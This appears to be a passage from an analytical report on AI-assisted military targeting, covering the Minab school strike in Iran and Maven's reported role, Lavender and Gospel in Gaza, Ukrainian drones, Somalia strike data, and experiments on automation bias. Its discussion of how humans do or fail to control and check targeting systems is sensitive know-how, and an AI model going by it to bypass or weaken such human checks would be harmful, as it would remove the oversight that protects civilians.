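Everyone who handled the target between the database and the launch had some chance to stop the strike. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews have traditionally taken part in target reviews. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officers who said reviewers would normally also check each target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed something odd, they could ask for software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for it at Minab, and reviewers who saw only old information had little reason to.

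Target vetting is optional under U.S. doctrine. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder could not establish whether Central Command used it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs, after the military had spent two decades concentrating on counterterrorism. The Office of Senator Kaine (2026) wrote that the school had been on lists of "verified" targets, but that term means little if nobody knows how the targets were verified.

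Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut such units across the Pentagon. No one on the team reviewed the Minab site, which officials blamed on the cuts and on a decision to leave the team out of planning. A review would have mapped the civilian surroundings, but the officials did not know whether it would have raised doubts about the site. Such reviews had been routine in recent years but were never mandatory.

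U.S. forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the officials said the order for such an assault also left less time to finalise them. CNN reported in July that the database contained warnings. KEYT, a television station that carried CNN's reporting, said senior commanders bypassed notices that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Common Dreams cites three CNN sources on the notices and gives "expediency" as the reason for ignoring them. Analysts had not been able to update everything before the strikes began.

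Officials in the Pentagon inquiry give a different account, saying that confidence in the military classification remained high at every stage. One of them admitted in Focus.ua's *Провал розвідки і технологій*, a Ukrainian summary of the Bloomberg report, that Minab was a lesson in not being too sure of one's intelligence. Both accounts could be true. If a large share of the records on Iran carried a warning about their age, reviewers may have come to treat it as routine, and a general warning would not have told them which site had become a school. But a commander who knows that many records are out of date has a reason to recheck buildings on the edge of a town first. The most important thing the unpublished report could settle is probably which commanders saw the warnings and what they did about them.

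A stop command after launch would have been useful only to someone who already knew about the school. Military Times reported that the school was fewer than 100 yards from the naval installation, so from far away a hit on it would have looked much like a hit on the base.

### Whether AI played a part

Within days of the strike, critics suspected that AI had chosen the school. In a letter of 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had then verified it. Albergotti's sources rejected the suspicion, saying that the base would have been a deliberate target from a list Central Command had compiled over decades, while the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti also argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because even an internet search could have found the school.

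Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, also thought the missile had simply flown to the coordinates it received. He had no inside knowledge of the strike.

Six months later, the officials in the Pentagon inquiry named over-reliance on AI as one of the causes. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed a fault in its software. People familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the data. They added that users often come to rely on such tools for things the contracts never promised.

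The old label predates the war by many years, and no published evidence shows that a model misread an image of the school, which supports Albergotti's sources. Their account is still compatible with the officials' allegation that people checked less because they thought the software was checking for them. The officials have published no messages, logs or interviews to support this allegation. Blaming the software may suit a command that approved the target, while Palantir has an obvious interest in clearing it.

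The claim that AI would have caught the error is weaker. A system with the right sources and instructions could have caught it, but Maven was in use at Central Command and the school still ended up on the target list. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said the new functions had already caught some anomalies. If so, there was a real gap between what users expected and what the software did, and the company could close at least part of it.

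How much the ranking mattered is also uncertain. According to The Decoder, Claude, a language model from the U.S. company Anthropic that Palantir had built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. None of the officials has said whether the school was one of them, or whether people would have attacked the site that day without a recommendation. A Guard navy base would have been an obvious target with or without one.

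### The UN findings and the unpublished report

A UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September 2026 that the United States had failed in its duty under Article 57 to do everything feasible to verify the target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in March from the first reports of outdated data. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, because U.S. forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts concluded the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base next door. The State Department rejected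 the findings as not credible.

The mission says that U.S. forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not adequately check it, while the American officials describe an old entry for a military facility. Both may have played a part, since the old entry could have made a report about a commander more believable. But if the commander was the real target, a review of the building's classification would have been only one of the checks that failed.

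Whether a commander was reckless depends on the warnings. A commander who reasonably trusted a well-kept database might have made an honest mistake under the test discussed in the Karadžić appeal. The commander's belief would be much harder to call reasonable if the database had included an instruction to check again.

Investigators reportedly submitted the Pentagon's report in April. In October, advisers to Hegseth told staff that it would not appear until after the 3 November elections, though nobody had made a final decision on the timing, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon maintained that the investigation was still going on. A House bill would give it 30 days from completion to send the report to the armed services committee, so the department could delay indefinitely by never declaring the work complete.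 The Senate's draft also seeks to compel the release of this and other investigations of civilian harm.

As of early July, the Pentagon had also not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the final phase of its damage assessment, which the agency almost always carries out. The agency keeps the database and would have learned the most from a detailed comparison of the record with the ruins.

Counts of the dead at the Minab school differ. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's April figure of 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Drop Site also found at least 156 dead, with the same numbers of children and teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg gives more than 150 dead, including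 at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, or 182 in all, but Gulf News cites state media for 168 deaths in total. Mehr News Agency's *Iran’s military chief vows to avenge Minab martyrs blood* gives 175. Iran's president has spoken of 168 murdered children, according to Al-Ahed News' *Pezeshkian Vows Iran Will Never Forget Minab School Attack*. Some of the difference may come from people using 168 both as the number of children killed and as the total death toll.

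### Reasoning from accidents

Investigators can trace an error through an organisation, which is rarely possible with statistics. On the *Vincennes*, one operator's false reading made the others' reports seem to confirm it. At Minab, the analysts, lawyers and commanders all appear to have relied on the same classification, so their agreement added little evidence that it was correct. The Tornado's attackers had no outside view of the air traffic to check their screen against. Adding another source, such as a recent photograph or a neighbouring unit's radar picture, therefore seems more useful than adding another reviewer.

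Accident investigations reveal little about how often errors occur, because they cover only attacks that went badly wrong and that somebody noticed. A mislabelled warehouse that burns down empty may never get an inquiry, and nobody counts the attacks that a careful reviewer cancelled. One school among more than 1,000 targets therefore does not mean the error rate is one in 1,000. The Pentagon could estimate the rate by drawing a random sample of the first day's targets and checking each record against images from that week. If four records out of 200 were wrong, that would suggest about 20 errors in every 1,000, with a wide margin of error. Palantir's new functions have found anomalies, but a rate cannot be calculated without the number of targets they examined.

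It is also hard to know whether another design would have prevented each attack. The evidence is strongest for the Tornado, because the British board could infer from the aircraft's actual path that a short delay would probably have changed its classification. For the *Vincennes*, the closest comparison is the *Sides*, whose captain judged the same aircraft correctly. But the *Sides* was not in the same gun battle, so the difference may be due to the situation rather than the people or their displays. At Minab, a link between the databases, a civilian-harm review or a recent image might each have saved the school, but repeated reviews changed nothing, which is a reason for caution about all three.

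The cases differ in how well they support the three claims about control. Narrower search criteria would very plausibly have prevented the Tornado from being shot down. A tighter focus area would not have helped at Minab, because the school was next to a real base. Rogers had full authority to shut the system down, but he fired because he believed he was about to be attacked. The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 had the right information but no known way to suspend the target. Shutdown authority would have helped at Minab only if it had included the power to freeze a target's database entry seven years before anyone planned to attack it.

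## Reports from units that use AI to identify targets

Apart from accident inquiries, evidence about how armed forces use AI identification comes from officials, manufacturers, officers who speak anonymously, and outside groups that count civilian deaths. Each sees only part of the process, and several have products to sell or conduct to defend. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, reviewed reports on American, Ukrainian and Israeli systems up to September 2024. They often struggled to tell which technologies a system contained, and without privileged access they found it difficult to identify its part in a particular attack. They therefore treat the reports as signs of a trend, and that seems about right for most reports.

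### How Maven builds a list

Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, developed models that detect objects in drone video and satellite images. Users see those detections alongside other data on a platform called Maven Smart System. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. Many of the people involved said very little about the system until recently, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

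In Iran, Maven collected information on enemy positions from radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and electronic communications, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Military Times reports that the software then combines this material in one interface, classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans, and that Claude, the language model inside Maven, ranks the targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

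The drafts matter because Article 57 leaves the legal judgement to the people who plan or decide upon an attack. A lawyer can correct a draft from software as well as one from a junior colleague, but because the draft is a justification, the lawyer starts with the reasons in favour of the strike. A draft based on an outdated record may also be as persuasive as one based on a good record. Military Times does not report how often lawyers change or reject the drafts.

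A person may have little left to do at the end of this process, as in the Link 16 example a Palantir representative gave Janes. Rozouvan also reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that in trials a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on with a phone or tablet. These trials are weak evidence of how Central Command used the software in Iran.

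Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of Central Command, said in a statement broadcast by Democracy Now!, a U.S. news programme, that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also said that AI can turn processes that used to take hours, or even days, into seconds. Cooper is in a position to know both things, but his first claim is about approval and doesn't establish who wrote the ranking rules or whether an analyst who distrusts the ranking can switch it off.

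Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British business, rejected the suggestion that Maven rushes commanders. In a BBC interview republished by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, he attributed the faster pace to the efficiency that Maven makes possible. When the BBC asked the Pentagon who would be responsible for a mistake, it declined to say, citing operational security. Karen Gibson, a retired general who was Central Command's director of intelligence, told a panel that a commander would ultimately be responsible, "not a machine or a software engineer".

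### Accuracy and pace

The most widely quoted figures on Maven's accuracy come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent.

These figures are probably reliable, because the Pentagon had little reason to make its own system look worse than its analysts. But they are at least two years old, and Palantir and the Pentagon have changed the software since. They also leave out the proportion of ordinary objects that Maven mistook for targets, so readers can't work out how many of its alerts were false. And they measure image recognition, which mattered less for sites that were on target lists before the war, such as the one at Minab.

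In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior U.S. Air Force intelligence officer, said an experimental Air Force system had been about 25 per cent accurate in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence. He said its accuracy was low because it had been trained on the wrong data.

A correct detection can also lead to a disputed attack. In October 2019, U.S. special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, reports that Maven detected a vehicle 300 metres away that people had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. A man named Barakat lost his right arm, and two of his friends died. He told the U.S. broadcaster NPR that he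 was on his way home from work at an olive press. The U.S. military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people mistook it for a hostile one. Maven's role is reported in *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, while the account of the passengers comes from a survivor. No published official record supports either.

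The pace in Iran is easier to establish, because officials wanted to publicise it. U.S. forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day and about 2,000 in the first four, so they hit at most about 330 a day over the next three days. A White House count of 8 April put the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. U.S. forces therefore hit roughly three times as many targets on the first day as on an average day afterwards.

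Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes Bloomberg's finding that, during preparation, planning staff matched sites from the target library in days rather than the weeks or months this took in earlier conflicts. They had to reassess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets in that time.

It is unclear how many of those targets came from Maven. The Decoder reports roughly 1,000 suggestions on the first day, but Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports hundreds of strike coordinates. If the lower figure is right, a good share of the first day's targets were added to the list some other way. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics gave this warning at a Washington hearing in September. The published totals are consistent with the warning but don't prove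 it, because they include only the targets U.S. forces struck, not those they checked and dropped.

### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's army reportedly used two systems to produce targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, Gospel selected and ranked buildings and other infrastructure, while Lavender identified people as targets, at one point 37,000 of them. Most were suspected junior members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Analysts received the results, and if they judged something to be a target, a more senior intelligence officer could confirm the strike.

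Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from an April 2024 article by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and dealt directly with these systems. They described software that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

By this account, people set the search criteria through the training data and the cut-off score. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that it applied the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. The cut-off score changed over time. When the army defined an operative more broadly, the system began to identify police officers and civil defence staff as targets. An officer said that on days with too few targets above the cut-off,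 the army lowered it and attacked, and that superiors kept demanding more targets.

People chose every one of these settings, which is a form of human control. But if the account is accurate, they used the cut-off to keep up the supply of targets. A lower cut-off adds the people the model identifies with the least confidence, so the list would have become less reliable on the days the army lengthened it.

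The officers also said that the army checked a random sample of several hundred names early in the war and found Lavender about 90 per cent accurate. After that, commanders allowed staff to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, because the militant groups' armed wings had no women. If the 90 per cent figure held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were listed wrongly. That estimate isn't supported by the sample if the army later lowered the cut-off for inclusion, and being on the list did not mean that the army attacked the person.

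The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that it does not contain a list of operatives whom forces may attack. The army said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

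The two sides disagree partly over words, because a database that combines sources and scores people could fit both descriptions. They also disagree about what analysts did, and they rely on different kinds of evidence. The army cited its directives, which set out what analysts should have done. The officers described what they did, but anonymously and each from one part of the process. The six officers' first-hand accounts broadly agree, which is good evidence that quick approvals happened but weaker evidence of how common they were.

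The evidence on Gospel includes an on-the-record statement by Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli army until January 2023. He told the news site Ynet in 2023 that staff had once produced 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that a machine first used in the 2021 war produced 100 a day, of which the army attacked half. This suggests that somebody was declining targets, though Kochavi didn't explain whether the other half failed a check or had to wait for aircraft.

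Later reporting supports what Abraham's sources said about the number of civilians they could put at risk for a junior militant. In December 2024 *The New York Times* reported that an order of 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, and the army acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack that day. This reporting doesn't establish whether analysts checked Lavender's lists. To find out, someone outside the army would have to compare a sample of the entries with the intelligence available at the time.

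### Ukrainian drones

In Ukraine, the more important use of AI is in the weapon itself. With "last mile" targeting, an operator flies a small attack drone by video to the area, finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. The software then steers the drone the rest of the way, even if Russian jamming cuts the link. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in 2025 that this kind of autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent.

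Such a drone needs no search criteria in the usual sense, because its software follows a patch of the image that a person has picked out and doesn't have to recognize a tank. It also needs no separate focus area, because it attacks only that object, within seconds. By the time the link fails, the person has done nearly all the verification that anyone will do. The software still has to keep track of which object the person marked, and it can get this wrong, for instance if smoke hides the marked vehicle and the tracker picks up another one beside it.

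Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that the operator always commands the strike itself, to protect civilians. Every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the publication said the same. These companies know how they designed their products but are less likely to know how each brigade uses them, and a company that let its drones choose targets would have had little reason to tell a reporter.

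Matviyuk's second reason for keeping a person in the loop is easier to believe because it is less flattering. Automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets at the front because both sides camouflage their equipment, so Ukrainian companies keep a person involved partly because people are better at finding targets. Ukraine also had a basic version of Maven to help find Russian vehicles, people and buildings, and Airwars describes its results there as mixed.

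This is a less secure basis for human control than a rule would be. Matviyuk supports using people "less and less" as drone operators, and his company is working on more autonomous functions. He thinks autonomous targeting already suits large offensives in which the targets are in the open. If recognition improves or the enemy stops hiding, the practical reason for leaving the choice to the operator disappears, and the companies' concern for civilians would be the only reason left.

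### Somalia before and after Maven

Public evidence on whether AI identification changes the number of civilians killed is scarce. Shabibi tried to provide some in a November 2026 study for Airwars, which has tracked alleged U.S. strikes in Somalia since 2007. The study compares the two years before December 2017, when Maven arrived at Baledogle Airbase according to Manson's book, with the two years after. The Pentagon has not disclosed which strikes used AI, so the comparison is between periods, and Maven may have played no part in many of the strikes in the second period.

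The figures below come from *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the news site Bot Mutiny's summary of the study, except for the last row, which is calculated by division.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged U.S. strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
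| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If each strike had been as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19.

The increase in the share of harmful strikes, from one in seven (about nine of 64) to slightly more than one in five (about 33 of 153), is also uncertain. Even if the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap of that size would turn up by chance about one time in six. The rise in the number of strikes is far too large to be chance, and Shabibi considers it consistent with Maven's purpose of finding more targets and speeding up the targeting cycle.

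Maven was one of several changes. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that until then, U.S. forces had needed near certainty before a strike. They had also needed to show that a person posed a threat to the United States. The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that afterwards commanders could target anyone they deemed a member of al-Shabaab, the Islamist group fighting Somalia's government, with less vetting by other agencies. Shabibi acknowledges these changes and adds that lower-ranking officers could now approve strikes and that the military relied more on private contractors.

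These rule changes would probably lead to more strikes and more harm per strike with or without AI. They came about nine months before Maven, so the pre-Maven period includes some months under the looser rules. Airwars could test this explanation by also splitting its data at March 2017. If strikes and deaths had already jumped by December, Maven could not have caused the jump.

An even simpler possible explanation is that the troops hardly used the AI. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports in a review of Manson's book that the special operators in Somalia found Maven's software useless and disconnected it. "It may as well have been in a closet," Manson writes. If they left it disconnected for most of the two years, the study compares two periods with hardly any AI in either.

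Manson's accuracy figures make the operators' decision easy to understand. The first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. They may have done better in Somalia, since developers had trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars. Manson adds that the operational risks of a mistake were lower there, presumably without counting the risks to Somalis.

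One strike in the second period shows how much harm people's own errors could cause. On 1 April 2018 a U.S. drone killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam in a pickup truck. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes how a task force watched live video, logged everyone who got into the truck, and mistook the woman and child for one adult male. Some of the staff were inexperienced, but the investigation found that they had followed standard procedures. The Intercept attributes the misidentification to the people watching the footage, so a detector that correctly distinguished women and children might have helped if one had been available and the task force had believed it.

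The number of dead is also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts locally reported civilian deaths over the whole campaign at 91 to 167, whereas U.S. forces have confirmed five. Airwars depends on local reports, which are scarce where al-Shabaab controls the phone network. More journalists and researchers investigated the strikes from 2018 onwards, including Amnesty, which found 14 civilian deaths in five strikes. This attention could have raised the second period's count even if U.S. forces behaved no differently, but it would not explain the difference between Airwars' figures and the official ones.

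In reply to Shabibi's questions, Palantir said that Maven's "superior technology" is critical to deterring wars and to protecting civilians in them, but it gave no figures. Bot Mutiny notes that the published article contains no response from the Pentagon. The Intercept's version of the article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That conclusion is fair, but the same data could hardly have shown a modest reduction. The headline also implies that Maven is to blame for the deaths, which the study can't support.

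### Which controls are visible

In this section, a control counts as visible if someone with direct knowledge has described a person using it, and as asserted if the only evidence is a policy, a company's general assurance or an official's promise.

| Case | Search criteria | Focus area | Shutdown authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven in Iran | Partly visible: senior officials set the priorities, but the ranking rules are not public | Unclear | Asserted: people approve each strike |
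| Lavender and Gospel | Visible in officers' accounts, which the army disputes | Unclear below the level of Gaza as a whole | Asserted: analysts may reject a target |
| Ukrainian drones | Visible: the operator marks the object, by manufacturers' accounts | Visible: the operator flies the drone there | None once the link fails |
| Early Maven in Somalia | Partly visible: rules on whom to attack, and models trained on local footage | Visible only as a wide zone of hostilities | Visible: operators disconnected it |

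Somalia is the clearest case of people shutting down an identification system. They did it because the software was no use to them, and nobody had to prove that it was dangerous. A unit today might find that harder. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, made Maven an official programme with its own place in the Pentagon's plans and told all the services to adopt it by September. Commanders can presumably still ignore its recommendations, but few units will be able to stop using it once neighbouring units and headquarters share the same lists.

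Operators of the Ukrainian drones choose their targets most directly but are least able to correct that choice. This is a reasonable trade-off for most of the flight, since the operator is watching the actual object seconds before impact. With Lavender, the situation was nearly the reverse. An analyst could stop an attack but, by the officers' account, had neither the time nor the information to see a reason to.

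Officials mostly promise that a person will approve each strike, which is separate from the three controls. Outsiders can't tell how long approvals typically took during the Iran campaign, and the military probably couldn't find out either. According to Shabibi, the number of strikes that Maven aided remains classified. Airwars reported in March 2026 that the U.S. military has no way of knowing whether it used AI in a specific strike. If so, staff who discovered a fault in Maven could switch it off but could not trace which attacks had depended on it.

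## Experiments on how people supervise automated advice

Outsiders can't tell how often a targeting staff approves wrong recommendations, because they don't know which ones were wrong. In an experiment, researchers plant the errors themselves, so they can count how often participants approve them. They can also give one group advice from software and another group the same advice from a human analyst, to see whether people treat the two differently.

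Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong output, as the Patriot crew did in 2003 when it fired at a British Tornado. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system gave no alert. Staff at Central Command made this second error if they did expect Maven to flag stale intelligence before the Minab strike and took the absence of a warning as reassurance. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a system's advice despite evidence that it is the more reliable source. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, give the example of the *Vincennes* crew, who disregarded correct data from Aegis.

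### How often wrong advice misleads people

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an early large survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of planes and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, based on the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten planes, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, a supposed team member, either an algorithm or a human analyst, then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or switch. The researchers made the recommendation right or wrong at random.

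Participants switched after 23 per cent of the recommendations. They switched most often for a human analyst when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested and trained, but more often for the algorithm when the adviser was still in testing. Much of the advice was right and most participants needed help, so the 23 per cent does not measure automation bias. They had correctly classified an average of 2.65 of the five practice planes, and guessing would have given 2.5. An analyst who has spent years looking at aircraft would have less reason to switch.

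In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, did the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group.

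Those percentages include rounds with correct advice, which couldn't mislead anyone. For the rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates are 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3), after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The intervals do not overlap. In the earlier invented example with 198 false alerts, a targeting unit whose reviewers erred at the cadets' rate would let about 16 through.

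Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI explain the gap, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77 per cent of practice planes correctly, against 52 per cent for the public. The statistical model adjusts for this, but comparing equally skilled people would be more convincing. The public also answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. Only about 45 per cent of the invited cadets took part, for a small course bonus, so the volunteers may have been keener than the rest. Researchers could isolate the effect of training by teaching half of a class about AI errors and then testing everyone. They would also need to test experienced targeting staff, because the cadets were about 22 and not yet officers.

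The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and concludes that aversion was much more common than automation bias. This figure is doubtful because it apparently includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, although Kahn and colleagues describe selecting rounds in which it disagreed. A cadet who was right and kept the answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice. The cadets classified 2,360 planes, received AI advice on 44 per cent of them, and did half of the rounds at the easier level, which makes about 519 easier rounds with AI advice. The published comparison covers 516, almost all of them. Kahn and colleagues do caution that people may have kept an answer because they were sure of it, not because they distrusted the AI.

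The same counting problem would make automation bias look rarer than it was. The total seems to include rounds in which a person's first answer was already wrong and the AI recommended the same wrong answer, so the person had nothing to switch. The public made more initial mistakes than the cadets, so the true gap between the two groups could be larger than the published one.

### Strike approvals in Israel

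For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross rebuilt the interface of a real system that supports targeting decisions and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were to assess target intelligence from either AI or human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to AI because it seems objective, or prefer human assessments because they worry about AI's limitations.

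Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants approved strikes more readily on information from human officers than on information from the software, especially if they expected high civilian harm. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky gives no percentages for the difference and warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

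The study's great advantage is that its participants were military personnel deciding about strikes on a realistic screen. But comparing approval rates shows only which source people trust more, and they may trust both too much. If they approved 90 per cent of the human analysts' targets and 80 per cent of the software's, the result would count as aversion to the software, even if a careful reviewer would have approved only half of each. To find automation bias in the ordinary sense, researchers have to count how many wrong recommendations people accept.

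The result is also hard to reconcile with the accounts of Israeli officers who described approving Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds. Those accounts may not have been typical. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. The result and the officers' accounts could also both be accurate, since an analyst may distrust a system and still approve its output quickly because a superior has ordered it and is waiting for more targets. Kahn and colleagues attribute errors of that kind to the organisation's procedures, and suggest testing them in experiments with whole teams. An experiment in which people decide alone, with no superior demanding targets, would not detect these errors.

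Reluctant reviewers may also approve more strikes than trusting ones did in the past, if they have far more candidates to review. In Shereshevsky's illustration, an AI system produces 50 targets a day and a human-led process finds 100 a year. Reviewers who rejected half of the AI system's targets would still approve 100 in four days.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked 54 trainee officers in Australia in August 2024, and another 27 that September, to act as the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon protecting soldiers on reconnaissance. The trainees could see the possible target themselves in 20-second clips, where someone appeared carrying a rifle or a camera, or in other clips a gun or a phone. An on-screen label, styled like a military recognition system's,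 was correct, wrong or missing. The trainees had orders to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent.

The labels had no significant effect. The researchers suspected that the first clips were too clear, so they darkened and blurred them for the second group. Correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still made no significant difference. Wrong labels did not measurably mislead participants, but correct ones did not measurably help those who needed it. When a person in military clothing was wrongly labelled in the clear clips, the researchers' model puts the chance of a correct decision at 94 per cent if the person carried a rifle. The chance falls to 32 per cent if the person carried the camera, which had an unusual shape, meaning that about two-thirds of participants would have shot them.

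With so few participants, a large effect could also go undetected. In the blurred clips, the estimated chance of correctly shooting at the rifle was 87 per cent with a wrong label and 70 per cent with no label, but even this difference was not statistically significant.

Participants remained confident in their decisions even when they were wrong. Many reported that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. The researchers reasonably conclude that people rely on what they see in simple situations. This result probably applies best to someone like a Ukrainian drone operator, who watches the vehicle before marking it. It applies much less to an analyst who reads the database entry "naval base" and has no image recent enough to check it against.

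### Explanations and confidence

In the Israeli study, more detailed information eliminated the gap between the software and the human officers. According to the abstract in Schneier, "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and encouraged people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. Neither finding shows that explanations help people reject wrong recommendations, since explanations may instead make all advice more persuasive, including wrong advice.

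An invented example illustrates the difference. Suppose that reviewers receive 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| What the explanation does | Right recommendations approved | Wrong recommendations approved |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation: reviewers approve 60% of everything | 48 | 12 |
| Makes all advice more persuasive: reviewers approve 80% of everything | 64 | 16 |
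| Helps reviewers to tell them apart: they approve 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones | 64 | 6 |

Overall approval rises from 60 to 80 per cent in the second case and to 70 per cent in the third, so researchers who recorded only approvals would conclude that aversion had fallen in both. But the explanations would cause four more mistaken approvals in the second case and prevent six in the third. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that simplistic explanations and mentally demanding ones can both increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs in that review made users think critically about an output and verify it independently.

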